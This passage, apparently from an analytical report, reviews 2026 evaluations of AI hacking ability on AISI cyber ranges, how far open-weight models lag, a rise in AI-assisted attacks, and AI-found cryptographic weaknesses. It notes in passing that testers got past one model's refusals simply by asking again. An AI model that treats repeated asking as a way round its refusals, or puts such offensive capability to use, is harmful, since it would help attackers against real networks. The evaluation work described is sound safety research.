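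The two positions are compatible. Horne was talking about what attackers would do with the tools available to them, while the December post was about what the best models could do in a laboratory with their safeguards off. On 24 November, between the two statements, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen since September but exploited no new kinds of weakness, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The Zero Energy result does not contradict this, but it suggests that the reassurance may not last once attackers have models as good as GPT-6.2 Astra.

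The NCSC's position has moved considerably since its previous assessment, in 2025. It then saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not keep up. In British intelligence assessments, that phrase normally means a chance of roughly 40% to 50%, and "likely" means 55% to 75%. The December phrase "possible – perhaps likely" spans the two. The judgements can't be compared exactly, because the December phrase comes from a blog post rather than a formal assessment and concerns company networks in general rather than critical systems. But the December statement was about models that already existed rather than a risk two years away.

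The change was partly due to timing, since the November assessment appeared before AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra. The assessment was meant to look two years ahead but needed a public supplement after four weeks, more because the analysts' evidence was quickly going out of date than because their work was poor.

### When a new test is beaten at the first attempt

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the new tests and that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". In July, Constantin's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (2026) had already reported that models were becoming too capable for the hacking benchmarks.

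Part of the problem is that models improve while a range is being built. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking task that the best models could manage would roughly double in five months. At the faster rates it estimated in July for larger token budgets, that length would grow eight- to fourteen-fold over the same period. If AISI had made Zero Energy just too hard for the best model at the start of the work, the range would have been too easy by the end. To build a test that lasts, designers have to aim at models that don't exist yet, which requires a good forecast.

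AISI's forecasts have been too low. According to Thesis9, the institute has revised them upwards repeatedly this year and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing. A well-calibrated forecaster should revise down about as often as up, so repeated upward revisions suggest that the forecasts have lagged behind the evidence. De Zoete's surprise is the best available evidence that Zero Energy marks a trend break, but it is weak without a numerical forecast. If AISI published its expected success rate before each new test, as OpenAI did for some of GPT-4's results, outsiders could see how surprising the outcome was.

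Zero Energy is already saturated, but it can still show how efficiently models break in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had perfect scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third of the time and cost less than half as much. Cost is also useful to defenders because it affects how many targets an attacker can afford. Tokens per solution would be a better measure of ability, since a company can cut its prices without improving its model.

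The gap between AISI's ranges also makes the jump hard to measure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts the new range with "The Last Ones", but the institute can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is. Models finished "The Last Ones" in April and Zero Energy by November, which could reflect steady progress or a sudden improvement in the autumn. Results from other models on ranges of intermediate difficulty would help to tell the two apart.

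A range with adjustable difficulty might stay useful for longer than one that a model either passes or fails. AISI could switch defences on one at a time, record which of them stopped each model, and give credit for partial progress. Its plan to separate the two starting points is a step in this direction. However, the November results won't be comparable with later ones unless AISI reruns the old models, because repairing the router in effect creates a new test.

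## Open-weight models catching up, and the attacks seen in 2026

OpenAI can vet the customers of GPT-6.2 Astra, monitor what they do with it and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A company that publishes a model's parameters gives up these controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and train away its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies.

A jump in a restricted model's hacking skill matters to officials even if no criminal ever uses that model, because open-weight models have so far reached each level some months after the best closed ones. AISI's test of Mythos in April was therefore also an early look at what anyone might soon be able to download. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several tests within weeks, but OpenAI could still block requests and ban users, which nobody can do once an open-weight model reaches the same level.

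### How AISI measures the gap

AISI measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding the closed model whose scores it matches and counting the months between their release dates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July, tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow hacking tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten runs at "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens per run.

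| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |

AISI summed this up as a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. This understates how far V4-Pro lags, since it did worse on the range than a model that was seven months older and had not been the best at hacking even when it was new. AISI gave the range results less weight because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also could not tell why a model got stuck. For example, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck, either because it lacked a particular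 hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

The narrowing is plausible but not well established. The 2026 figure comes from two models, and the 2025 figure from internal tests. AISI also warned that the July result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the February frontier, before those jumps.

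The gap in ability can also grow while open-weight models stay the same number of months behind. At the rate of progress AISI estimated in February, the best models' time horizon grows about 1.8-fold in four months and 2.8-fold in seven. If it doubles every 67 days, the fastest rate in AISI's July estimates for the same token budget, it grows about 3.5-fold in four months and 9-fold in seven. At the faster rate, defenders would have the same time to prepare for a much larger change.

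The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though the extra runs would not help if the model got stuck at the same step each time. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

### Kimi K3 and the trouble with matching

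Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have decided to withhold the weights. The size of the gap between Kimi K3 and frontier models depends heavily on which results in CAISI (2026) one uses.

K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of its ten attempts, just over three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32. Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16, so by this measure K3 was about five months behind. The most capable American models averaged 28.5.

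The third measure was ExploitBench, a set of 41 Chrome flaws for which Mythos Preview had written 21 complete exploits. K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but wrote no complete exploits, while the best American models wrote 20 on average. K3 had not caught up at all in writing complete exploits, the skill in which Mythos had most clearly broken the trend.

The two agencies concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, given access to the network. AISI had used the same words about Mythos in April. K3 had finished the range in only one of ten attempts and could not write a complete exploit, so the matching conclusions wrongly suggest that the models were equals. That result is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

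The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on another model's answers, might explain the uneven result. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of it. A model trained on them could do well on general tests and still be poor at exploits. If this is right, a closed model's safeguards stop individual users and also slow the spread of its most dangerous skills to other models. This explanation remains a conjecture about how Moonshot trained the model.

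Irregular also found large differences between tests. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as much more reliable over long attacks than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in the same suite. On a harder set, K3 made progress but had no verified solutions.

The choice of test can even reverse a ranking. In an earlier evaluation of Chinese models, NIST included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and Anthropic's closed Opus 4. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, gpt-oss scored slightly higher, 49.5% against 46.9%, which on its own would have suggested that the gap between open and closed models had closed. But gpt-oss scored far lower on CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark, with 42.2% against 66.7%.

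### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compares it with the model that represented the closed frontier in June.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three new ranges AISI used. "Doing Life" is a small company network with the protections that basic security guidance recommends: antivirus software on every machine, no weak login methods and signed traffic. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. In "Doing Life Advanced", the model starts outside the network with no login details, and its only target is a vulnerable website that AISI left exposed. The machines behind the site have up-to-date software, and the accounts on them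 have fewer privileges. The third range, Zero Energy, has no planted attack route.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 completed, average step 20 | 2 of 10 completed, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 completed | none completed, best run reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

These ranges are more realistic than "The Last Ones" because both models had to work around antivirus software. But the ranges still had no active defenders, no cloud services and no penalty for setting off alarms.

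The claim that the models match on three ranges depends on only two of them, because both models scored zero on the third and one could still be much closer to succeeding. With ten attempts, luck could also hide a real difference. If Mythos 5 could complete "Doing Life" half the time and Kimi only a fifth of the time, Kimi would still do at least as well in about one comparison in nine. The models completed a similar number of steps on average, which makes such a large difference less likely.

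More seriously, AISI did not test exploit development, where K3 had been furthest behind in July. K3.1 Pro may have closed that gap too, but the range results do not show this. AISI's finding supports only the narrower conclusion that anyone can now download a model that attacks lightly protected company networks about as well as a leading closed model from June.

Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not need to modify it. Each successful run cost about $42, but most runs failed. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, one break-in would cost about $140 on "Doing Life" and $420 on the advanced version. Both amounts are far less than a skilled person would charge.

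AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, within the July range. But Epoch AI had found Mythos 5 only modestly better on cyber benchmarks than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Counting from that announcement, defenders had about seven months before Kimi's weights were published.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the US government used export controls in June to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. By November, foreigners could download a model that performed about as well on AISI's ranges. The order may have delayed foreign access to this level of capability, but it could not stop another company from building an equivalent model.

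If the gap holds again, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's November result on Zero Energy between March and June 2027. The NCSC's forecast that this would happen during 2027 is therefore rather cautious. The forecast could still be wrong, because the gap has been observed in only a handful of models.

### What was forecast and what happened

In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally transform attack and defence in cyberspace. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said. This forecast is hard to check because "transform" could describe many outcomes.

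On 22 September, three months after the warning, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, when the NCSC launched its annual review, Martin reported that experts had still not observed a matching rise in exploitation. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

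Three weeks later, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model run hacking tools by itself. Security professionals had built these frameworks to test their clients' defences. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the attackers tried many weaknesses in internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some attacks caused downtime, while others gave the intruders a foothold for later use.

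Artex is the best known of the frameworks. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it, and it was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October, according to Martin. In November the security company CrowdStrike said that a group linked to China had used it to target more than 200 organizations, according to the related news list in Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Many of those organizations may have kept the attackers out.

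The statements of early and late November can both be true. If hackers who used to work by hand switch to AI tools, AI-assisted attacks rise even when the total stays the same. Detection may also exaggerate the trend, because the frameworks are noisy and easy to recognize, and security teams that had read the warnings about Artex were presumably looking for it. But a careful attacker who used AI quietly would not appear in the count.

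### Newest models or cheap ones

The models that officials had called a step change probably contributed little to the attacks of autumn 2026. The NCSC found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that the tools the agents ran provided no capability that a typical attacker lacked. It attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to the frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

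The dates support this reading, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November and cannot have started a rise that began in September. GLM-5.2, V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are more plausible candidates, though the frameworks may have mattered more than any of these models. The resellers make the cause harder to identify because they sell unauthorized access to companies' models, possibly including some of the newest. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used resellers.

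An attack can cost very little. In a laboratory test by the Dutch government's cyber security centre, the AI tool Artex took over an outdated server running GitLab, a program for storing and managing code, in 35 minutes for €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). It is not possible to tell from the price what kind of model Artex used. At the prices in AISI's July comparison, €2 would buy between two and three million tokens of Opus 4.6, or well over 100 million of V4-Pro, and either amount might be enough to take over a server with known flaws.

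Even among frontier models, most of those that got into outside organizations' systems during the summer's security tests used basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, rather than their most advanced skills.

Earlier evidence of misuse also shows attackers using AI mostly for familiar work. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, before it announced Mythos. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) reports that 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware, while 6.5%, or about 54 accounts, had used it to move through a network they had already entered. AISI's ranges mainly test this movement within a network. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, so more skilled users may be missing.

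In 2025, before there was any talk of a step change, the NCSC judged it almost certain that by 2027 AI would help attackers exploit known flaws and increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. It based that forecast on steady improvement and wider access, and the forecast matched the autumn of 2026 better than a warning about unprecedented new abilities would have.

This weakens one version of the argument that a step change means danger. A criminal who can break into a neglected server for €2 gains little from a model that can defeat a hardened network. As long as neglected servers are plentiful, attackers' costs, the available frameworks and the number of unpatched systems are a better guide to the harm attackers will do in the next few months than higher scores from frontier models.

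The evidence does not refute the longer-term warning, because the conditions for it have only recently arrived. Sceptics point out, as Epoch AI reported in June, that GPT-5.5 rivalled Mythos Preview on many tests and its launch brought no catastrophe. But OpenAI could monitor its customers, and less than two months had passed since the launch. Attackers have had a downloadable model at the level of Mythos 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, only since November. The NCSC dates the rise in attacks from September, about three months after GLM-5.2 came out in June. If attackers take as long to adopt Kimi K3.1 Pro, its effects would appear in early 2027. The clearest sign that the jump in frontier capabilities had reached criminals would then be successful attacks on organizations with up-to-date software and good basic security.

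### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The NCSC has argued both sides of this question. In its annual review, it expected the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders as AI improves. Defenders own the systems, so they can install monitoring, change the design and decide what counts as normal behaviour, whereas an intruder must work unnoticed in someone else's network. The NCSC said defenders would have to invest in AI to use this advantage.

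Some of the benefits are already visible. The British government planned a four-week pilot, Project DROMOS, in which frontier models looked for weaknesses in its networks. It extended the project to live systems, where the models found hundreds of possible problems, some critical. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, about joint work with the NCSC, also covers making systems harder to attack and improving threat detection. Defenders also usually get the strongest models first, at least when companies restrict access as Anthropic did with Mythos.

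In September, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made the opposite case in the agency's *One does not simply defend agentically*. He began with security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an exploit works and can try again when it fails. A defender's AI often gets no clear signal of success, because a quiet network may be safe or may contain an undetected intruder.

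Mistakes also harm defenders more than attackers. An attacker usually wastes a few tokens on a failed exploit, but a faulty firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Chismon concluded that a person must weigh and take responsibility for each defensive action, which slows defenders down while attackers run at machine speed. He thought defenders should start by using AI for low-risk jobs, such as summarizing intelligence for human analysts, and keep improving security by traditional means.

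The two positions differ mainly in timing. Chismon was describing what defenders can safely automate now, while the annual review covered the longer term. The government is funding the longer-term version, and has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that will initially detect and block attacks. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC imagines agents finding weaknesses and defending against them without necessarily needing human intervention. Chismon thinks how to make such autonomous action safe is still an unsolved problem.

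His argument is stronger for responding to attacks than for finding flaws. A defender looking for bugs gets the same clear signal as an attacker, because a crash or a working exploit proves the bug exists. This probably explains why the record patching came before any visible rise in attacks. The difficulty begins once a fix is available, when thousands of organizations have to install it without breaking anything.

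The gains are therefore likely to be uneven. A browser maker that finds its own bugs and updates its users automatically may well become safer. An organization with an old, unmaintained server does not benefit from better patches, and any attacker can now look for that server for a few euros. The NCSC judged that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything in the attacks it had seen by late November.

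## US agencies and unpublished findings: classified systems and encryption

The British warnings of 2026 relied mainly on tests that AISI had published, so outsiders could compare what officials said with what the models had done. American officials twice issued warnings based on results that the public could not inspect. One was about the NSA's own classified systems, and the other was about the encryption that protects much of the internet.

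### The NSA's test of Mythos

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA had told him that Claude Mythos Preview broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The NSA made no public statement, so the public had only Warner's summary of what officials had told him. In April, British ministers and Ofcom had described the same AISI result quite differently, but readers could check those descriptions against the original.

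The press coverage was no more precise. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026) describes the NSA as one of the model's early testers. Its opening paragraph makes a weaker claim than the headline, that the agency reportedly discovered multiple vulnerabilities in its own systems while testing Mythos. Many vulnerabilities are useless to an attacker, so a model that found flaws in almost every system would be impressive but much less alarming than one that took control of them.

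Published tests make the strongest reading of Warner's claim hard to believe. The newer Claude Mythos 5 later failed in every attempt to break into AISI's Zero Energy range, even though the range had no active defenders. Mythos Preview should therefore have struggled if it started with nothing and faced classified systems at least as well protected as Zero Energy. Either many of the NSA's systems were weaker than AISI's range, which is possible if they ran old software, or the testers gave the model substantial help, or "broke into" meant something less than taking control.

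To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need to know:

- **Where the model started.** Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so somebody must have connected the model or given it a copy to attack. A login, a network diagram or the source code would have made its job far easier.
- **What counted as a system.** "Almost all" could mean nine test machines out of ten or hundreds of working networks.
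- **What counted as breaking in.** Running a program on one machine is a long way from reading the secrets stored on it.
- **Who else took part.** Skilled staff may have chosen the targets and rescued the model when it got stuck, and there may or may not have been a security team trying to stop it.
- **Which version the NSA had, and on what budget.** AISI's results for two checkpoints of Mythos Preview differed a lot.
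- **How people do on the same systems.** The NSA employs some of the best hackers in the world and presumably tests its own defences.

The last item matters most in deciding whether the result is a step change. Suppose the agency's own testers usually get into 85% of these systems in two weeks, and Mythos got into 95% in six hours. The model would then have got into only slightly more systems than people do, but 56 times as fast. That speed would still be serious, because defenders need time to notice an intruder. But the result would show that the systems had been vulnerable all along, not that the model could do something nobody had done before.

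Warner's claim still makes it likely that the test went badly for the NSA, because an agency has little to gain from telling its overseers that its defences failed, unless it wants money or powers to repair them. The US government also placed export controls on Mythos in June, which shows that officials took the model's abilities very seriously, whether or not this test was the reason. But the public evidence cannot show whether there was a jump in ability, or how large it was.

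### What public-key encryption rests on

The alarm about encryption was about the mathematics behind it rather than weak networks. Public-key encryption lets two people who have never met exchange secrets over a line that others can watch. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps another key secret for unlocking it. The keys are related, so the encryption is secure only if working out the private key from the public one is too hard in practice.

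RSA, one of the oldest such systems, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Suppose the receiver picks the primes 5 and 11 and publishes their product, 55, together with the exponent 3. To send the message 7, the sender calculates 7³ = 343, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 13. The receiver uses the two primes to calculate (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, then finds a private exponent that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 40, in this case 27. The receiver then raises 13 to the power 27 and divides by 55, which leaves a remainder of 7, the original message.

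An eavesdropper sees 55, 3 and 13. Anyone who can factor 55 into 5 and 11 can calculate the private exponent as easily as the receiver did. Real RSA keys commonly use a product of more than 600 digits, which is far too large to factor with published methods.

Nobody has proved that factoring such numbers has to be hard. People trust RSA because good mathematicians have tried to break it for decades and failed. A much faster factoring method would weaken every existing RSA key on the day someone found it, and it might run on ordinary computers. The older worry about quantum computers depends on somebody building a sufficiently powerful one, and outsiders can follow that progress to some extent. No patch would fix a weakness in RSA's mathematics, because the programs would be working as designed. Users would have to switch to encryption based on a different kind of mathematics.

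### Why messages stolen years ago are at risk

Most systems use the public-key step only to agree on a short secret, then use that secret to encrypt the rest of the conversation by a faster method. An eavesdropper who has recorded everything can break the public-key step years later, recover the secret and read the conversation. The NSA (2026) said in its 2 December press release that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose.

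A discovery can therefore expose messages already sent. Suppose a ministry needs its messages to stay secret for ten years, will finish replacing its encryption at the end of 2029, and expects nobody to break the old method before 2040. Its last vulnerable messages will no longer be sensitive by then. But if a mathematical advance moves the expected break to the end of 2032, every message sent with the old method from 2023 onwards will still be sensitive when it can be read. A faster upgrade would protect the messages of 2028 and 2029, but nothing can protect those of 2023 to 2026 if a hostile state has already recorded them.

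Public-key methods are used for digital signatures as well as encryption. These signatures let a device check that an update comes from its maker. Recordings of old signatures are of little use to a spy, but anyone who can forge new ones can install their own software. The NSA was especially worried about signatures built into hardware, since the owner may be unable to change the algorithm for as long as the device lasts. It advised buyers to demand quantum-resistant protection when purchasing equipment. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, accidentally reversed this point and wrote that buying stronger safeguards could create lasting vulnerabilities.

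### Two attacks that outsiders could examine

Anthropic had published an example of such a discovery in July 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures intended to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model took 60 hours to find the attack, with about $100,000 in usage costs.

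Halving the strength cuts the attacker's work by far more than half, because cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the work. A scheme with 128 bits of strength takes about 2^128 steps to break. A machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would need roughly eleven trillion years to break it, but only 18 seconds to break a scheme with 64 bits.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so the withdrawal affected no users. An equally effective attack on a method in daily use would have forced banks, governments and browser makers to spend years replacing it, with no safe way to discuss why.

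On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both rely on structured lattices, regular grids of points in very many dimensions, in which some problems seem hard even for quantum computers. The attack has no practical use at present. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) explains that it beats existing methods only at key sizes much larger than any in use, and is considerably slower at current sizes.

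An attack that is faster in theory can still be useless in practice if it adds a large fixed number of steps. Suppose the best old attack takes 2^(0.3n) steps for a key of size n, and a new one takes 2^(0.2n + 100). The new attack is faster only when n is above 1,000. At n = 500, it takes 2^200 steps against 2^150 for the old one, about a quadrillion times as many. This invented example shows why researchers can truthfully report a better attack without putting any current key in danger.

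Outside cryptographers reviewed the lattice result at Anthropic's encouragement. They found that the attack needed a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already impractical, according to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026). Anthropic nevertheless said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which the government wants everyone to adopt. This is the best argument for what the NSA calls cryptographic agility, which means building systems so that their owners can quickly replace one algorithm with another. Anyone who could follow the mathematics could judge the lattice attack within days, but only a small group could judge the findings behind the warning two days later.

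### The warning of 2 December

The NSA issued its press release a day after the NCSC announced a "major step change" in hacking. The agency urged owners of national security systems, which handle classified or military government information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) defines this as a family of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency's new reason for hurrying was that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use".

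The move to quantum-resistant encryption was already under way. NIST had been publishing standards for it since 2024, and in March 2026 Google had brought its recommended deadline for adopting them forward to 2029. The NSA (2026) had announced its own measures around the start of October, under an executive order on quantum threats. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that a 1 January deadline was already approaching under CNSA 2.0, the agency's list of approved algorithms.

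On the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office issued a milder joint statement. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies, including Cloudflare, backed the government's advice. Cloudflare carries a large share of web traffic, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that it had been briefed. Anthropic and OpenAI followed with a joint statement on 5 December. A day later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios, reported on what the companies had told the government in private.

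| Who | How serious the findings were |
|---|---|
| NSA, 2 December | "a significant threat", alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing |
| NSA and two other agencies, 2 December | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" |
| Prince, 3 December | "Yes, it's a big deal" |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Not "an immediate threat to the public" |
| VandeHei, 6 December | Not yet a break, but plausibly one with enough computing power |

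These descriptions are consistent with each other but leave much open. A threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate for a few targets, or become widespread in three years. The British government's description of the risk as neither imminent nor pervasive rules out both possibilities. The difference may only reflect loose drafting, but readers had little besides the wording to judge by.

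"Enough computing power" is just as vague. Anyone can break any public-key system with enough computing power, so the claim is informative only if somebody could afford the amount required. A break that costs $10 million would immediately endanger state secrets and large banks, while one that needs every chip in the world for a decade would be of theoretical interest only.

The NSA did not identify the algorithms at risk, but the statement published by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI narrows them down. Each company had come across weaknesses in part of the internet's cryptography on its own, while its researchers were testing unreleased models. These weaknesses have nothing to do with the lattice result, and they leave NIST's post-quantum standards intact. The remedy is to move to those standards, which replace older public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves, so the weaknesses are very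 probably in one or more of the older methods.

The companies' actions are better evidence of how serious the findings are than the words they use to describe them. Both are moving up the conversion of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, and plan to convert the most critical systems sooner. This work is expensive and disruptive, and they are among the few organizations that know what the findings are. The two companies also found weaknesses separately. If they found the same ones, a capable third company could probably find them too, but the statement does not say whether they did.

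The mixture of alarm and reassurance immediately caused a sharp fall in the price of Bitcoin, which depends on digital signatures to establish ownership. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how severe the threat was. Rumours that AI was close to settling P versus NP, a problem with implications for encryption, had made people nervous the week before. By Saturday, an unnamed American official felt it necessary to say that people did not need to hoard food.

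### Reports that the government asked for a pause

VandeHei's account is journalism based on unnamed sources. He reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The talks began in the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies paused.

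Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries a more definite Reuters report, in which two unnamed people said all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic paused in October, and Google's research had nearly stopped in November. The Information and The New York Times had already reported pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. The pause very probably happened, since several newsrooms reported much the same thing, although their sources may overlap.

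VandeHei's other main claim has much less support. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" before release, and that the NSA's scrutiny was in some ways like a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or describe what the NSA had found in them. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, repeated these claims but noted that her publication had not verified VandeHei's report.

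On 8 December the NSA rejected the idea that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The denial is compatible with the reports, because an agency could ask three companies to stop one line of work without slowing AI as a whole.

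In their joint statement, the companies did not confirm a pause either. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to prevent both their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They defended the testing that produced the findings. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived repeated attempts to break it, and the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

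A day later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government should decide who sees such work. His view is compatible with the statement, which was about what the decision should be, not who should make it. But his remark suggests that OpenAI was readier to accept official control than the statement alone implies.

The NSA was considering rules that would last longer than a pause. Reuters reported that people in the AI industry might need American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and that the agency wanted to see any significant code-breaking result first. The rules would also make it harder for commercial users to search for weaknesses with AI. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. If the government imposes them, they will be the strictest American controls on cryptography since the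 1990s, when it tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption and eventually failed.

### Testing before release

By December the NSA had a large part in testing new models. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had still not published the text on 10 September (CBS News, 2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reports that later in August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to every model. The agency had taken a key role in the new testing programme, but the deputy director did not name the companies taking part.

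The order of events suggests the NSA's experience with Mythos in June helped shape this programme, but nobody outside the government can confirm it. An agency that had just seen a commercial model get into its systems, or just find many flaws in them, would want to see the next model before its release. Because the NSA has real classified systems to test on and some of the government's best code-breakers to judge the results, it could also create tests that AISI cannot.

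On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The accord is voluntary too. Within ten weeks Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited it in response to the encryption alarm, saying it was critical for the companies to act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". Clayton oversees the NSA and chairs the administration's AI task force. A company may not feel free to refuse when the official who reviews its unreleased models asks it to keep a promise, whatever its legal obligations.

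Auditors may provide some outside checking. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. Auditors can examine a company's controls, but they cannot tell the public whether the NSA was right to hold back a model.

The British and American systems now differ mainly in what they publish. AISI publishes enough detail for readers to learn of faults in its tests, such as Zero Energy's misconfigured router. The White House had not published the text of the American framework a month after finishing it. If the NSA delays a model because of a badly designed test, outsiders will not be able to find the mistake.

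### What secrecy protects and what it costs

There is a good case for keeping the encryption findings secret for a while. Researchers who find a software flaw usually wait for a patch before they publish the details, and this patch will take years. The method would be valuable to any state with a store of recorded traffic. Rivals could use even a hint about which algorithm is weak, or how long the discovery took, to decide where to look and how much effort to spend. So the companies withheld their exact timelines as well as their methods.

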